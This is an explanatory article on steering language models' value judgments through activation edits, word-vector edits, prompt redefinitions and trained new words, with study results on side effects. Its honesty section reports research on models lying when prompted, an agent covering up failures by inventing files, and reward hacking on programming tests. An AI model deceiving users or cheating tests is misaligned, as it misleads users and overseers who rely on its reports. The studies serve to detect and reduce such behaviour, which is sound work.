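Some of the price effect also came from models misreading the question. They were originally asked for the value of "the purchasable good involved in the scenario", but some scenarios involve a second good. In one, the narrator sells counterfeit cancer medication beside an expensive clock. When models were instead asked what the object would cost to buy, regardless of its moral or emotional connotations, the correlation between morality and price fell from 0.89 to 0.01 in OLMo 3.1 32B and from 0.57 to 0.13 in Qwen2.5-72B. It remained significant in 5 of 19 models.

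The grammar effect was harder to remove by clarifying the task and remained significant in 6 of 11 models. Asking the models to reason step by step before rating reduced it to 0.16 or less in all 11. Showing them a few rated examples usually increased it, for example from 0.48 to 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Cho and colleagues found correlated moral, grammar and price scores in the activations of three models both before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to act as an assistant. Training a model to predict text is apparently enough to entangle these judgments. The researchers suggest this happens partly because people use the word *good* for deeds, sentences and objects, but they didn't test that explanation.

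### Reversing the moral direction

To test whether the model's representation of morality influences its other judgments, Cho and colleagues intervened on the moral direction. Ordinary directional ablation, h − (h·v)v, didn't change moral ratings reliably, so they subtracted the component twice:

h' = h − 2(h·v)v

They call this double ablation, although it reverses the component rather than removing it. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1) again, with a score of 2.6. Double ablation gives (3, 1) − 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.12, −3.16), which has a score of −2.6 and the same length as h. This reverses the order of all the texts along the direction, so a text that scored as highly moral now scores as highly immoral.

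The researchers reversed the direction at every token position, one layer at a time, while the model rated texts. In Qwen2.5-7B, doing this in the middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. Reversing the same direction while the model rated prices raised the correlation with real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. It also improved the model's agreement with people about grammar. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed a similar pattern.

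The edit did not affect ratings of animal size, state temperature or the wetness of weather in any of these models, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. However, these simple ratings don't test whether the edit affected more demanding abilities. Reversing the price direction left price ratings unchanged, probably because the models were already poor at rating prices.

It is odd that reversing v repaired the price ratings. If morality influenced them only through v, the reversal should have produced the opposite bias, with objects in immoral scenes rated as more expensive than they are. The moral ratings should also have become the opposite of human opinion, but they still agreed with it at 0.68.

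A likely reason is that the model also represents morality in other components. Suppose its price rating is the true price plus the moral score, with half of that score coming through v and half through other components. Removing the part along v leaves half the bias, while reversing it cancels the other half (−½ + ½ = 0). Cho and colleagues mention redundant representation as a possible reason single ablation failed. If this is right, the repair depends on v and the other components contributing equally, which may not hold in another model or task.

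An edit that damages one judgment and repairs another is easy to misjudge. An editor who tested only prices would report an improvement, and one who averaged the two correlations would see a slight rise and miss the loss in moral judgment. The improvement on prices also suggests that the edit affected something the model uses for moral evaluation, which is a reason to test moral judgment more closely.

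Cho and colleagues warn against using the method as a remedy, because suppressing morality to reduce the interference "may cause many other negative impacts on alignment". For many models, asking the clearer question about price gave much the same improvement without changing the activations.

### Twenty values on a circle

Grammar and price are easy cases, because hardly anyone thinks they should depend on morality. Values such as achievement, power and care for others are harder, because how much people prioritize one is related to how much they prioritize the others. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged such values on a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 20 values to test whether directions inside language models are arranged the same way.

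If 20 values are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 18° apart, and the expected cosine between two values k steps apart is cos(k × 18°). Achievement is next to power over other people, so their cosine should be 0.95. Achievement is five steps from the security of society (cosine 0) and ten steps from being a dependable member of one's group (cosine −1). By the overlap calculation, a shift of 2 along achievement should therefore raise the reading for power by 1.9, leave societal security unchanged and lower dependability by 2.

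Abootorabi and colleagues assembled 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. Most of the questions and value-laden answers came from a collection of human arguments, and a language model wrote most of the neutral ones. The researchers checked 100 generated answers by hand and found 89 valid. They sampled 200 examples per value, computed a direction for each value, and compared the cosines between all 190 pairs of directions with the circle.

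In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the best method used a sparse autoencoder and gave a rank correlation of 0.51 with the theory. The ordinary difference of means gave 0.46. The directions clearly resemble the circle, although many pairs are out of place. In the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use, the correlations fell to 0.33 and 0.24.

Within a model family, larger models fitted better. With the difference of means, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 base model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter model. But general ability doesn't guarantee a good fit. Gemma 4 31B, a much stronger model, reached 0.38, less than a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters.

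The method made a large difference. Some methods, such as the difference of means, derive a direction from the activations on contrasting texts. Others search for a vector that makes the model choose the desired answers. In Qwen3.5-9B, OPT, a method of the second kind, raised the choice of value-aligned answers by 9.6 percentage points, almost as much as the sparse-autoencoder method's 10.0. But the OPT vectors' correlation with the circle was only 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

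The researchers then steered the model towards each value and tested it on the other 19. Methods based on contrasting activations tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, as the theory predicts. The methods that searched for a vector produced changes almost unrelated to the circle. An editor who looked only at the target value couldn't have known which kind of side effect to expect.

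Two results weaken this comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, the second model tested this way, OPT gained 6.0 points on the target and the difference of means gained 17.6, so OPT's weaker steering may explain part of its irregular side effects. Across both models, a method's fit with the circle predicted orderly side effects only slightly better than its success on the target did.

The analysis also leaves out any side effect that all 20 directions share. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the directions before comparing them, and they made a similar adjustment to the steering results. If every direction contained a component that made the model more opinionated, for example, the adjustment would remove it from the analysis, but anyone editing the model with the original vector would still add it.

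A side effect can be predictable and still be unwelcome. Schwartz's circle describes how priorities go together in people. A user who wants career advice with more emphasis on achievement hasn't asked for less concern about being a dependable colleague, even if ambitious people tend to show less. Comparing a model with people reveals its mistakes in judgments such as grammar and price, but for priorities it shows only what is usual, and the editor still has to decide what is wanted.

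### Steering care against authority

Yu and colleagues, who derived directions for five moral concerns from short scenarios, also steered models by adding those directions to the activations. They limited each shift to 20% of the activation vector's typical length and scored the models on a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for the matching concern rose or fell almost linearly with the strength of the steering.

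To test whether the effect reached other values, the researchers computed a new direction by subtracting authority scenarios from care scenarios. Moral psychology predicts that a shift towards care should strengthen universalism and benevolence on Schwartz's questionnaire and weaken tradition and conformity. Across 14 models and six such predictions, 76% of the changes had the expected sign, compared with the 50% expected by chance. However, two of the six predictions concern broader scores built from the others, so the evidence is weaker than 84 independent tests would provide.

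The results also varied widely between models. All six predictions held in each of the four Llama models, but none held in the base version of Mistral-7B. Another prediction was that steering towards care would make a model describe its politics as more liberal, but this held in only 4 of 14 models. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because a single question is a noisy measure and training discourages models from stating political views. Several instruction-tuned models indeed showed no measurable change on that question.

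Steering did little harm to the models' general knowledge. Within the 20% limit, none of the 11 models tested lost more than 2.25 percentage points on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. At twice that strength, the largest loss was 5.2 points. Steering with a few sparse-autoencoder components instead of the full direction usually moved the moral scores further, but it lowered the MMLU score of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B by about 3.4 points even within the limit. All these tests measured which fixed answers the models preferred. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the same steering changed refusals, bias or toxicity in the models' writing.

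## Redefining a word in the prompt or in its word vector

The mildest way to change what *harmful* means to a model is to define the word in the prompt. The hospital could begin every conversation with "Here, a request is harmful only if answering it is likely to lead to an injury." This requires no access to the model's numbers, and the definition lasts only until the conversation ends. But the model keeps what it learned about *harmful* in training, so the old meaning can still influence its answers.

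### When *doctor* means *forest*

In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) measured this influence with a test modelled on the Stroop task from psychology, in which people take longer to name the colour of blue ink when it spells the word *red*. One prompt contains a glossary that defines *doctor* as *forest*, then asks for a word related to *doctor*. According to the glossary, the answer should be *forest*, but the usual meaning of *doctor* suggests *hospital*. A control prompt defines a neutral word such as *class* as *forest* and asks about *class*. The two competing answers stay the same, so a difference between the prompts should come from the familiar meaning of *doctor*.

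score = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

interference = average score with bland words − score with *doctor*

The scores use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. When the score falls by 1 nat, the odds of *forest* over *hospital* shrink by a factor of about 2.7. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the score was 16.6 with bland words and 8.0 with *doctor*. This interference of 8.6 nats shrinks the odds by a factor of about 5,500. But *forest* was still about 3,000 times as probable as *hospital*, so anyone who looked only at the model's answer would have missed the effect.

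Wang ran the test with 176 redefinitions, each in four phrasings, on 11 open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 nats (a factor of 3.7) to 2.71 nats (a factor of 15). It was smallest, at 1.16 nats, when the definition gave a word the meaning of its opposite, as in *small* for *big*, and largest, at 3.97 nats, for arbitrary swaps such as *doctor* and *forest*. Technical senses (*thread* as *process*) and alternative senses of ambiguous words (*jaguar* as *car*) were in between, at 2.54 and 2.66 nats.

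The antonym prompts used the phrase "a synonym of" and the others used "a word related to", which may explain part of the difference in results. The results therefore don't establish that reversing *harmful* would be easier than giving it an unrelated meaning. The test is also easy. *Forest* already appears in the prompt, so a model can do well by repeating it, without working out what the new meaning implies, such as that a "doctor" contains trees.

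Wang then used activation patching to find the activations that would restore the lost preference, using antonyms and five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. This method copies activations from the control prompt into the matching positions of the other prompt. Copying at three positions (the word being defined, its new meaning in the definition, and the word in the later question) restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference, depending on the model. Copying at the best two positions in the same layer restored 59% to 89%.

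When the activations for the new meaning came from a different redefinition, recovery fell in all 142 cases. This patch lowered the score of the familiar answer more than the successful patch did, but it failed because it lowered the score of the new answer much further. An editor who checks only that the old meaning has weakened could therefore miss that the new one has weakened more. The comparison doesn't show how the model links a word to its new meaning, because the borrowed activations usually belonged to another word, and activations for *cold* would not be expected to support *big*.

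### How one sentence can undo a definition

In a real conversation, other text follows the definition, and some of it uses the same words. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested the effect of this later text in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. They formed all 870 ordered pairs from 30 words, including *truth*, *good* and *bad*. For each pair, they told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were the other, then had it complete a sentence.

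After an instruction to interpret *letter* as *mouse*, for example, the model had to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray …". On average over all pairs, such instructions raised the probability of the redefined word (here *letter*) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word (*mouse*) from 18% to 2%. The researchers then inserted one sentence between the definition and the test, without any comment on it.

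| Definition | Inserted sentence | Effect on the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| *letter* means *mouse* | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| *letter* means *mouse* | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed: the model prefers *mouse* again |
| *mouse* means *letter* | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed: the model prefers *letter* again |
| *mouse* means *letter* | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened but not reversed |

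Without a definition, the same sentences had little effect. The pattern also held when the researchers tried four other wordings of the instruction on 56 pairs. The last row is closest to the hospital's situation. If a pharmacist mentioned "harmful gossip" after the hospital had defined *harmful*, the definition might have less effect.

The result covers one model and 30 words, and it doesn't show whether *truth* or *good* behaved differently from *chair*. Many of the pairs also mix parts of speech, so the model had to accept a verb where a noun belonged. Goworek and Dubossarsky point out a more basic limit, which is that the instruction concerned how to interpret a word, but the test measured which word the model produced. Merely mentioning a word in a prompt makes it more probable later, which may explain some of the shifts.

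### Removing gender from word vectors

Before current language models existed, researchers edited static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence and have no later layers to adjust them. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues found a gender direction by comparing pairs such as *she* and *he*. They then removed the component along that direction from words that should be gender-neutral, such as *nurse* and *programmer*. This is the same subtraction as directional ablation, except that it permanently changes the stored vectors. Crowdworkers judged 19% of the analogies produced by the original vectors to be stereotyped, compared with 6% after the edit.

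Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the bias remained. After the edit, *nurse* no longer leaned towards *she*, but it was still close to *receptionist* and other words that had leaned towards *she*. They had an algorithm sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters. The clusters matched the bias of 99.9% of the words with the original vectors and 92.5% with the edited ones.

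A word vector's position relative to thousands of others carries information that no single direction captures. If an editor removed a harm direction from the vector for *poison*, the vector could still be close to those for *arsenic* and *toxin*, and a later layer could use that closeness to recover the association with harm.

### Steering with output vectors

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, applied a similar idea to a language model's output table. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces each output vector e with

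e' = e + εWe

where W is a square matrix learned from examples and ε sets the strength. Since a word's score is the dot product of its output vector with the context vector c (the activations after the last layer), the score changes by ε·cᵀWe.

Suppose that W turns any vector (x, y) into (0, −y) and that ε is 0.5. Let the context vector after "That idea is" be (1, 1), and let the output vectors be (1, 2) for *stupid* and (2, 0) for *mistaken*. Before the edit, *stupid* scores 1 + 2 = 3 and *mistaken* scores 2, so *stupid* has a probability of 73% if these are the only two options. W turns the vector for *stupid* into (0, −2), so the word's score changes by 0.5 × (1 × 0 + 1 × −2) = −1. The score of *mistaken* doesn't change, and each word now has a probability of 50%. In a context with the vector (3, 0), the edit wouldn't change the score of *stupid*, whereas a blacklist that subtracts a fixed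 amount from the score of each unwanted word would lower it equally in both contexts.

To learn W for toxicity, Han and colleagues trained the model on toxic and non-toxic texts, using +ε for one kind and −ε for the other. They tested it mainly on GPT-2, a 2019 model, by generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. For the smallest GPT-2, the highest toxicity score among the 25 fell from an average of 0.527 to 0.296 after the edit. Perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text, rose from 25 to 37. A stronger setting reduced toxicity further but also made the text less fluent.

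Two comparisons make the result less impressive. On a larger GPT-2, a learned blacklist scored 0.270, almost as good as LM-Steer's 0.249, and produced texts with lower perplexity. Four students also compared LM-Steer's texts with those of unedited GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer's less toxic 24.5% of the time and GPT-2's less toxic 19.0% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

Han and colleagues listed the words that the learned matrix affected most. They were mainly insults, but one group contained *disabled*, *partisan* and *Republicans*, so the edit probably made some neutral words less likely too. As the researchers acknowledge, the method deals with wording, so a model that avoids the word *stupid* can still insult someone politely.

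### Teaching a frozen model a new word

Neologism learning adds a new word instead of redefining an existing one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, add one row to the input table for the new word and use the word in otherwise ordinary prompts. They pair each prompt with one answer that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't, then train the new row until the model prefers the fitting answers. Because training changes nothing else in the model, a prompt without the new word gives exactly the same output as before.

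The researchers tested this on Google's Gemma. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the model picked 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. A new word for *diverse* raised that chance substantially. Another new word meant *good* by Gemma's standards, which the researchers derived from the scores it gave its own answers. A request for an "extremely" good tiramisu recipe in this sense produced a recipe, and a request for an "extremely not" good one produced a refusal on safety grounds. Gemma scored its answers to these two kinds of request at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average. Both prompts contained the new word, so the difference doesn't show whether it works better than the ordinary *good*.

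Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ran larger tests on Gemma-3-4B with seven new words, for qualities such as flattery, refusal and brevity. They measured how much of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples each word closed:

gap closed = (score with the new word − ordinary score) / (score of the examples − ordinary score)

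On a flattery scale from 1 to 10, ordinary answers averaged 1.6 and the examples 8.5. Answers prompted with the new word closed 103% of the gap, so they were slightly more flattering than the examples. The average over all seven words was 92%, and the weakest was a word for long answers, at 36%.

A good prompt can often do as well as a trained word. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words for Mistral 7B. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for a plain instruction. The word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for the instruction. When they used both words together, the child-friendly figure dropped to 23.4%, so new words don't always combine the way ordinary ones do.

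New words have a clearer advantage over defining the meaning with examples in the prompt. On five of their seven concepts, Hewitt and colleagues found that ten examples closed 46% of the gap in Gemma-3-4B, while the trained words closed 101%. In the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten examples closed 86%.

### Does the model understand the new word?

All these results come from the action test. Results from the definition test are somewhat encouraging. After training a word on wrong answers, Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma to describe such answers, and its description included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it had not been trained on any descriptions. Instructions that another model condensed from such descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average.

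The cases test is harder to pass. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) trained words on pairs of answers with and without some behaviour, using two Qwen models and three behaviours. Words trained only on requests such as "Give me a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 setups when the model had to recognise the behaviour in new answers and compare answers consistently. The paper trained other words on questions that asked the model to name the behaviour, say whether an answer contained it, or choose a change that would remove it. These words passed for every model and behaviour, although one of the 18 runs fell just short. A vector can therefore make a model act in the right way without giving it a usable concept, and whether the model gains one depends in large part on the training questions.

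In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained vectors on definitions alone. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs about *hallucinations*, the fluent but false statements that models sometimes produce. They replaced every occurrence of the word with a new token and trained the token's vector to make these paragraphs more probable. Then they instructed Llama-3.1-8B not to generate the new token's concept and gave it 1,000 quiz questions. False answers fell from 28.7% to 21.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. Using the ordinary word *hallucinations* in the instruction had much the same effect (19.1% false, 15.5% correct).

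A second experiment shows that a long definition in the prompt has its own side effects. In *recasting*, a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the error. Sastre and Rosá told the model to recast and to ask a follow-up question.

| | Technique named in the prompt | Definitions in the prompt | New word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recast a faulty sentence | 16.7% | 94.0% | 62.3% |
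| Corrected a sentence that had no error | 70.3% | 90.1% | 53.9% |
| Asked a follow-up question | not measured | 63.1% | 98.0% |

When given the full definitions, the model recast almost everything and often failed to address the question. The new word was less effective but interfered less with the other instructions.

A trained vector also stores new facts poorly. When Sastre and Rosá trained one on a 35-page article about an invented tower in Montevideo, the model learned that the tower was a landmark there but made up its height and dates. A new sense of *harmful* that combines familiar ideas, such as injury and likelihood, should therefore be easier to teach than one that depends on a long list of hospital rules.

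### Adding a word or changing one

If the hospital overwrites the input vector of *harmful*, the change affects every text with that token, including a report on harmful algae. The hospital could avoid this by using a new word, such as *harmful-h*, which affects only prompts that contain it. It could then write in its standing instructions that the model should decline only requests that are *harmful-h*. A saboteur could also overwrite the input vector of *harmful*.

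Neither change helps with a question such as "What dose of paracetamol damages the liver?", because the model doesn't use a word's input vector when the word isn't in the prompt. To change how the model judges such a question, the hospital has to mention the word in its instructions or edit the layers.

None of these studies overwrote the vector of a single existing value-laden word, so none directly compares changing a word with adding one. Africa and Holmes offer indirect evidence from new words, which they used as labels to contain unwanted behaviour during further training. They normally started each new word's vector as a copy of the one for *thing*. When they started from *dangerous* instead, ordinary English prompts could bring out the behaviour more easily. A vector copied from a value-laden word apparently keeps some of that word's connections, and an edited *harmful* might also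 keep some of its old ones.

### Synonyms, translations and split words

**Synonyms.** Overwriting *harmful* doesn't change *dangerous*, so the model may apply different standards if the hospital's instructions use one word and a user writes the other. One has to measure how closely two words match in their effects, and the results can be surprising. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its new words and tried them in prompts. On average, the most common synonym closed 25% of the gap and the best one 39%. For a word that meant one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested *lack*. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened its replies from 43 sentences to 16. The model was frozen, so *lack* must already have had this effect before the new words were added.

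**Translations.** The French *nocif* has its own token or tokens, so an edit to the row for *harmful* doesn't reach it directly. Changes to the weights can affect translations too. When Africa and Holmes trained models to associate a behaviour with an English label, translations of the label could also bring out the behaviour, which suggests that the training had attached it to something the languages share in later layers. When the label was a new word, translations of the English description had almost no effect in two of the tasks, financial and sports advice. None of these studies changed the vector of an English value word and then tested its French equivalent.

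**Words in several pieces.** If a tokeniser splits *noxious* into *nox* and *ious*, changing the row for *ious* would also affect other words with that ending. Even a common word can have several rows, because many tokenisers treat *harmful*, *Harmful* and the same forms with a space in front as different tokens. Goworek and Dubossarsky added up the probabilities of four such forms for each word they tested. An editor would have to change all four, or the new meaning might be missing at the start of a sentence. New words don't have this problem, since the editor decides how many tokens they have. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes new words made of several trained tokens, which gives each word more numbers to hold its meaning.

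**Separate input and output vectors.** Hewitt and colleagues gave their new words only an input vector, so the model can follow them but never write them. Africa and Holmes also trained an output vector because they wanted the model to use the word in its answers. LM-Steer changes only the output side. If the input and output share one table of vectors, editing that table would also change how the model reads every word. Han and colleagues therefore applied the matrix to the context vector while the model runs, which gives the same scores and leaves the table unchanged.

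## Steering activations along an honesty or harm direction

Activation steering, unlike a new vector for *harmful*, doesn't depend on particular words, so it can change the answer to any question, including ones the editor never considered.

Suppose the hospital's model sometimes invents a database entry when it can't find a drug, and the engineer wants to steer it towards honesty. The engineer has to choose the texts that define the honesty vector, the layer and tokens at which to add it, and how strongly to add it. Each choice can affect how else the model's behaviour changes.

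### Choosing texts, layers, strengths and tokens

An "honesty" direction can vary with the texts used to compute it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used 200 pairs of prompts that led Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell the truth or to lie. If one prompt in each pair tells the model to lie, the direction may partly track obedience to that instruction. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared runs in which an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps) admitted a failure with runs in which it covered one up. It computed the difference separately for each type of task and then averaged the results. Otherwise, if most of the cover-ups had involved a broken tool, the direction would have partly tracked broken tools.

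Subtracting one contrast from another can also remove something that neither contrast removes alone. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for reward hacking, which here means passing a faulty programming test by cheating. They computed one vector by comparing sentences in which the model decided to cheat with the rest of its reasoning, and a second by comparing sentences in which it declined to cheat with the rest. The two vectors had a cosine of 0.35, probably because both kinds of sentence come shortly before the model acts. Subtracting one unit vector from the other removed the shared part.

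Huan and colleagues chose which layers to steer by finding the ones the model needed for lying. They told it to lie about the capital of Australia and looked at the fixed tokens at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found signs of refusal. Intermediate layers at these tokens favoured *Sydney* or *Melbourne* before the answer began. When they set the feed-forward outputs at these tokens to zero in roughly the first 15 of 32 layers, the model often told the truth. They then steered layers 10 to 15.

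For each behaviour, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured the widest range of steering strengths at which the model still wrote fluent, varied text. The limits lay between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, so an editor can't copy a strength from one model to another.

Ong and colleagues added the steering vector at every token of the prompt and the answer. Meek and colleagues added it only at tokens the model generated while reasoning. Adding it at the prompt's tokens can change how the model processes a question as well as how it answers.

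### Making a lying model more honest

When prompted to lie, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave honest answers 20% of the time. Huan and colleagues raised this to 60% by steering towards honesty and lowered it to 0% by steering the other way, with only a small loss on a general-knowledge test. They also stopped the model lying by switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, which reduced its false answers to the rate of its ordinary mistakes. Unlike steering, switching off these heads offers no intermediate settings.

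Steering a model towards honesty doesn't necessarily make it kinder. In one example, researchers told the model to lie maliciously to a user who had baked a slightly burnt cake. When they also steered its activations towards malicious lies, it claimed that lead paint had seeped into the batter. Adding the honesty direction to this steering removed the claim, but the model still blamed the user's "incompetence as a baker".

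Huan and colleagues also had the model act as a sales agent. In three rounds of dialogue, it tried to sell a simulated buyer a product with known advantages and limitations, and the researchers scored its honesty and its sales. They used different personality prompts to make the agent more or less honest, and sales fell as honesty rose. Steering towards honesty also reduced sales, but steered agents generally had higher sales scores than equally honest agents that were only prompted.

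The lost sales are a different kind of side effect from the entanglement Cho and colleagues found between morality and grammar. A buyer who hears about a product's limitations has a reason not to buy it, so a person who became more honest would lose sales too.

Li and colleagues tested an agent built on Qwen3-14B with tasks it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The agent could report the problem, or hide it by guessing or making up a file. The test set had 250 runs that ended honestly and 250 that ended in deception. A detector examined the activations before the agent had revealed whether it would report the problem or hide it, and the researchers steered only the 264 runs the detector flagged.

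| Outcome without steering | Runs steered | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Across all 500 runs, honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. The 50.0% reflects how the researchers built the test set, so it isn't an estimate of how often the agent deceives people. As a side effect, 13 of the 48 honest runs in the table's second row became deceptive after steering *towards* honesty.

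The 71.6% may also slightly overstate the effect, because Li and colleagues compared several strengths on the test set itself and chose the one that produced the most honest runs. A higher strength reduced deception further but produced more invalid runs. They did not try random vectors of the same size, so the result doesn't show how much of the change was specific to the honesty direction.

### Honesty and favourite colours

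*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) included questions to test whether steering towards honesty also changes answers that have nothing to do with honesty, which none of the results above shows. Its method, which is more elaborate than adding a vector, trains a small add-on that changes how some of the model's weight matrices transform their inputs, with one setting for honesty and an opposite one for dishonesty. The training data were 800 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they told the model it was honest or dishonest.

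Clark tested the add-on in Gemma-3-1B with 1,360 moral dilemmas from everyday life. Another 40 questions, about mathematics or arbitrary preferences such as a favourite colour, served as controls because honesty shouldn't affect the answers.

| Answers that changed | Trained add-on | Simple instruction in the prompt | Plain vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty questions | 29.9% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
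| Honesty questions, in the wrong direction | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Control questions | 47.0% | 13.4% | 0.0% |

With the add-on, the control answers changed more often than the honesty answers. Clark's overall score, which rises with intended changes and falls with others, was still much higher for the add-on (31.2) than for the simple instruction (4.5) or a prompt written by GPT-4o-mini (13.0). The ratio of unwanted to useful changes was about the same for the add-on as for the simple instruction, so the add-on's higher score seems to reflect a larger effect, not a more precise one. Plain addition had no effect here, and therefore no side effects.

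A changed answer means little if the model was already almost undecided, as it may well be about colours. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, Clark also reports how far the answers moved. From the dishonest to the honest setting, the average score (a log-ratio, in nats) rose by 1.6 on arbitrary preferences, twice the rise of 0.8 on the honesty questions that the edit was meant to change. On mathematics it rose by 1.0.

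### Anthropic's 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, gave an early warning about such effects. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder instead of contrasting texts. From the autoencoder's millions of components, called features, they chose 29 related to social bias and politics and varied the strength of each from −20 to 20. Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, and this usable range was the same for all 29 features.

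Within that range, features often changed the answers they were expected to change. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Turning up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The labels came from the texts in which a feature was active, and Anthropic concluded that these texts don't reliably predict what steering the feature will do.

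Steering with two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias in all nine categories tested. In a preliminary comparison, ordinary prompts had side effects similar to those of steering.

The study used multiple-choice questions, covered few behaviours and had noisy measurements. Later researchers scored free text and covered many more behaviours, and their results cast doubt on the idea that a single range of steering strengths works across behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found limits on strength that differed more than sevenfold between behaviours.

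*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* later found that fine-tuning can change what steering affects. Steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The difference did not show in overall scores.

### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues measured side effects much more systematically. They listed 67 behaviours, including giving examples, asking questions with care and detecting harmful intent, and steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. The results form a table with a row for each of these steered behaviours and a column for each of the 67 measured behaviours.

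To fill in an entry, for example the effect of steering thoroughness on the disclosure of uncertainty, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took 96 prompts, 16 from each of six kinds, such as coding tasks, angry complaints and requests on the borderline of harm.
2. For each prompt, the model wrote four texts at each of five strengths, or 20 texts in all.
3. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated how strongly each text disclosed uncertainty, usually on a scale from 1 to 4.
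4. The researchers fitted a straight line through the 20 ratings for each prompt, with strength on the horizontal axis.
5. They averaged the slopes of the 96 lines and multiplied the result by the width of the range of strengths.

Suppose the average rating for disclosing uncertainty rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4 as the steering strength for thoroughness increases from −0.04 to 0.04. The slope is 0.4 / 0.08 = 5, and multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.08, gives an entry of 0.4. Steering thoroughness across its whole usable range would then raise the average rating by 0.4 points.

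The full matrix required about 128,000 texts per model. After a correction for the large number of tests, 33% of the pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B showed a significant effect. On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed the ratings by about 0.007 points in a smaller control experiment.

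The number of side effects also depended on which behaviour was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed only nine. Editing how a model recognises harm may therefore have fewer side effects than editing its general style, at least in that model.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Some edits make a model elaborate, and others make it brief. If a(i) is how much steering behaviour i makes the model elaborate, and b(j) is how much behaviour j increases when the model elaborates, then

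effect of i on j ≈ a(i) × b(j)

Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policies raised its initiative by 1.09 points and made its advertising copy 0.89 points less punchy. Steering it towards minimal answers lowered its initiative by 0.90 points.

The judge gives longer texts higher ratings for almost everything, but this doesn't explain the pattern. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the effects, and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted the ratings for length. Overlapping definitions of the 67 behaviours don't explain it either, because in texts written without steering, the strongest pattern among the ratings accounted for only 8.6% to 10.0% of their variance.

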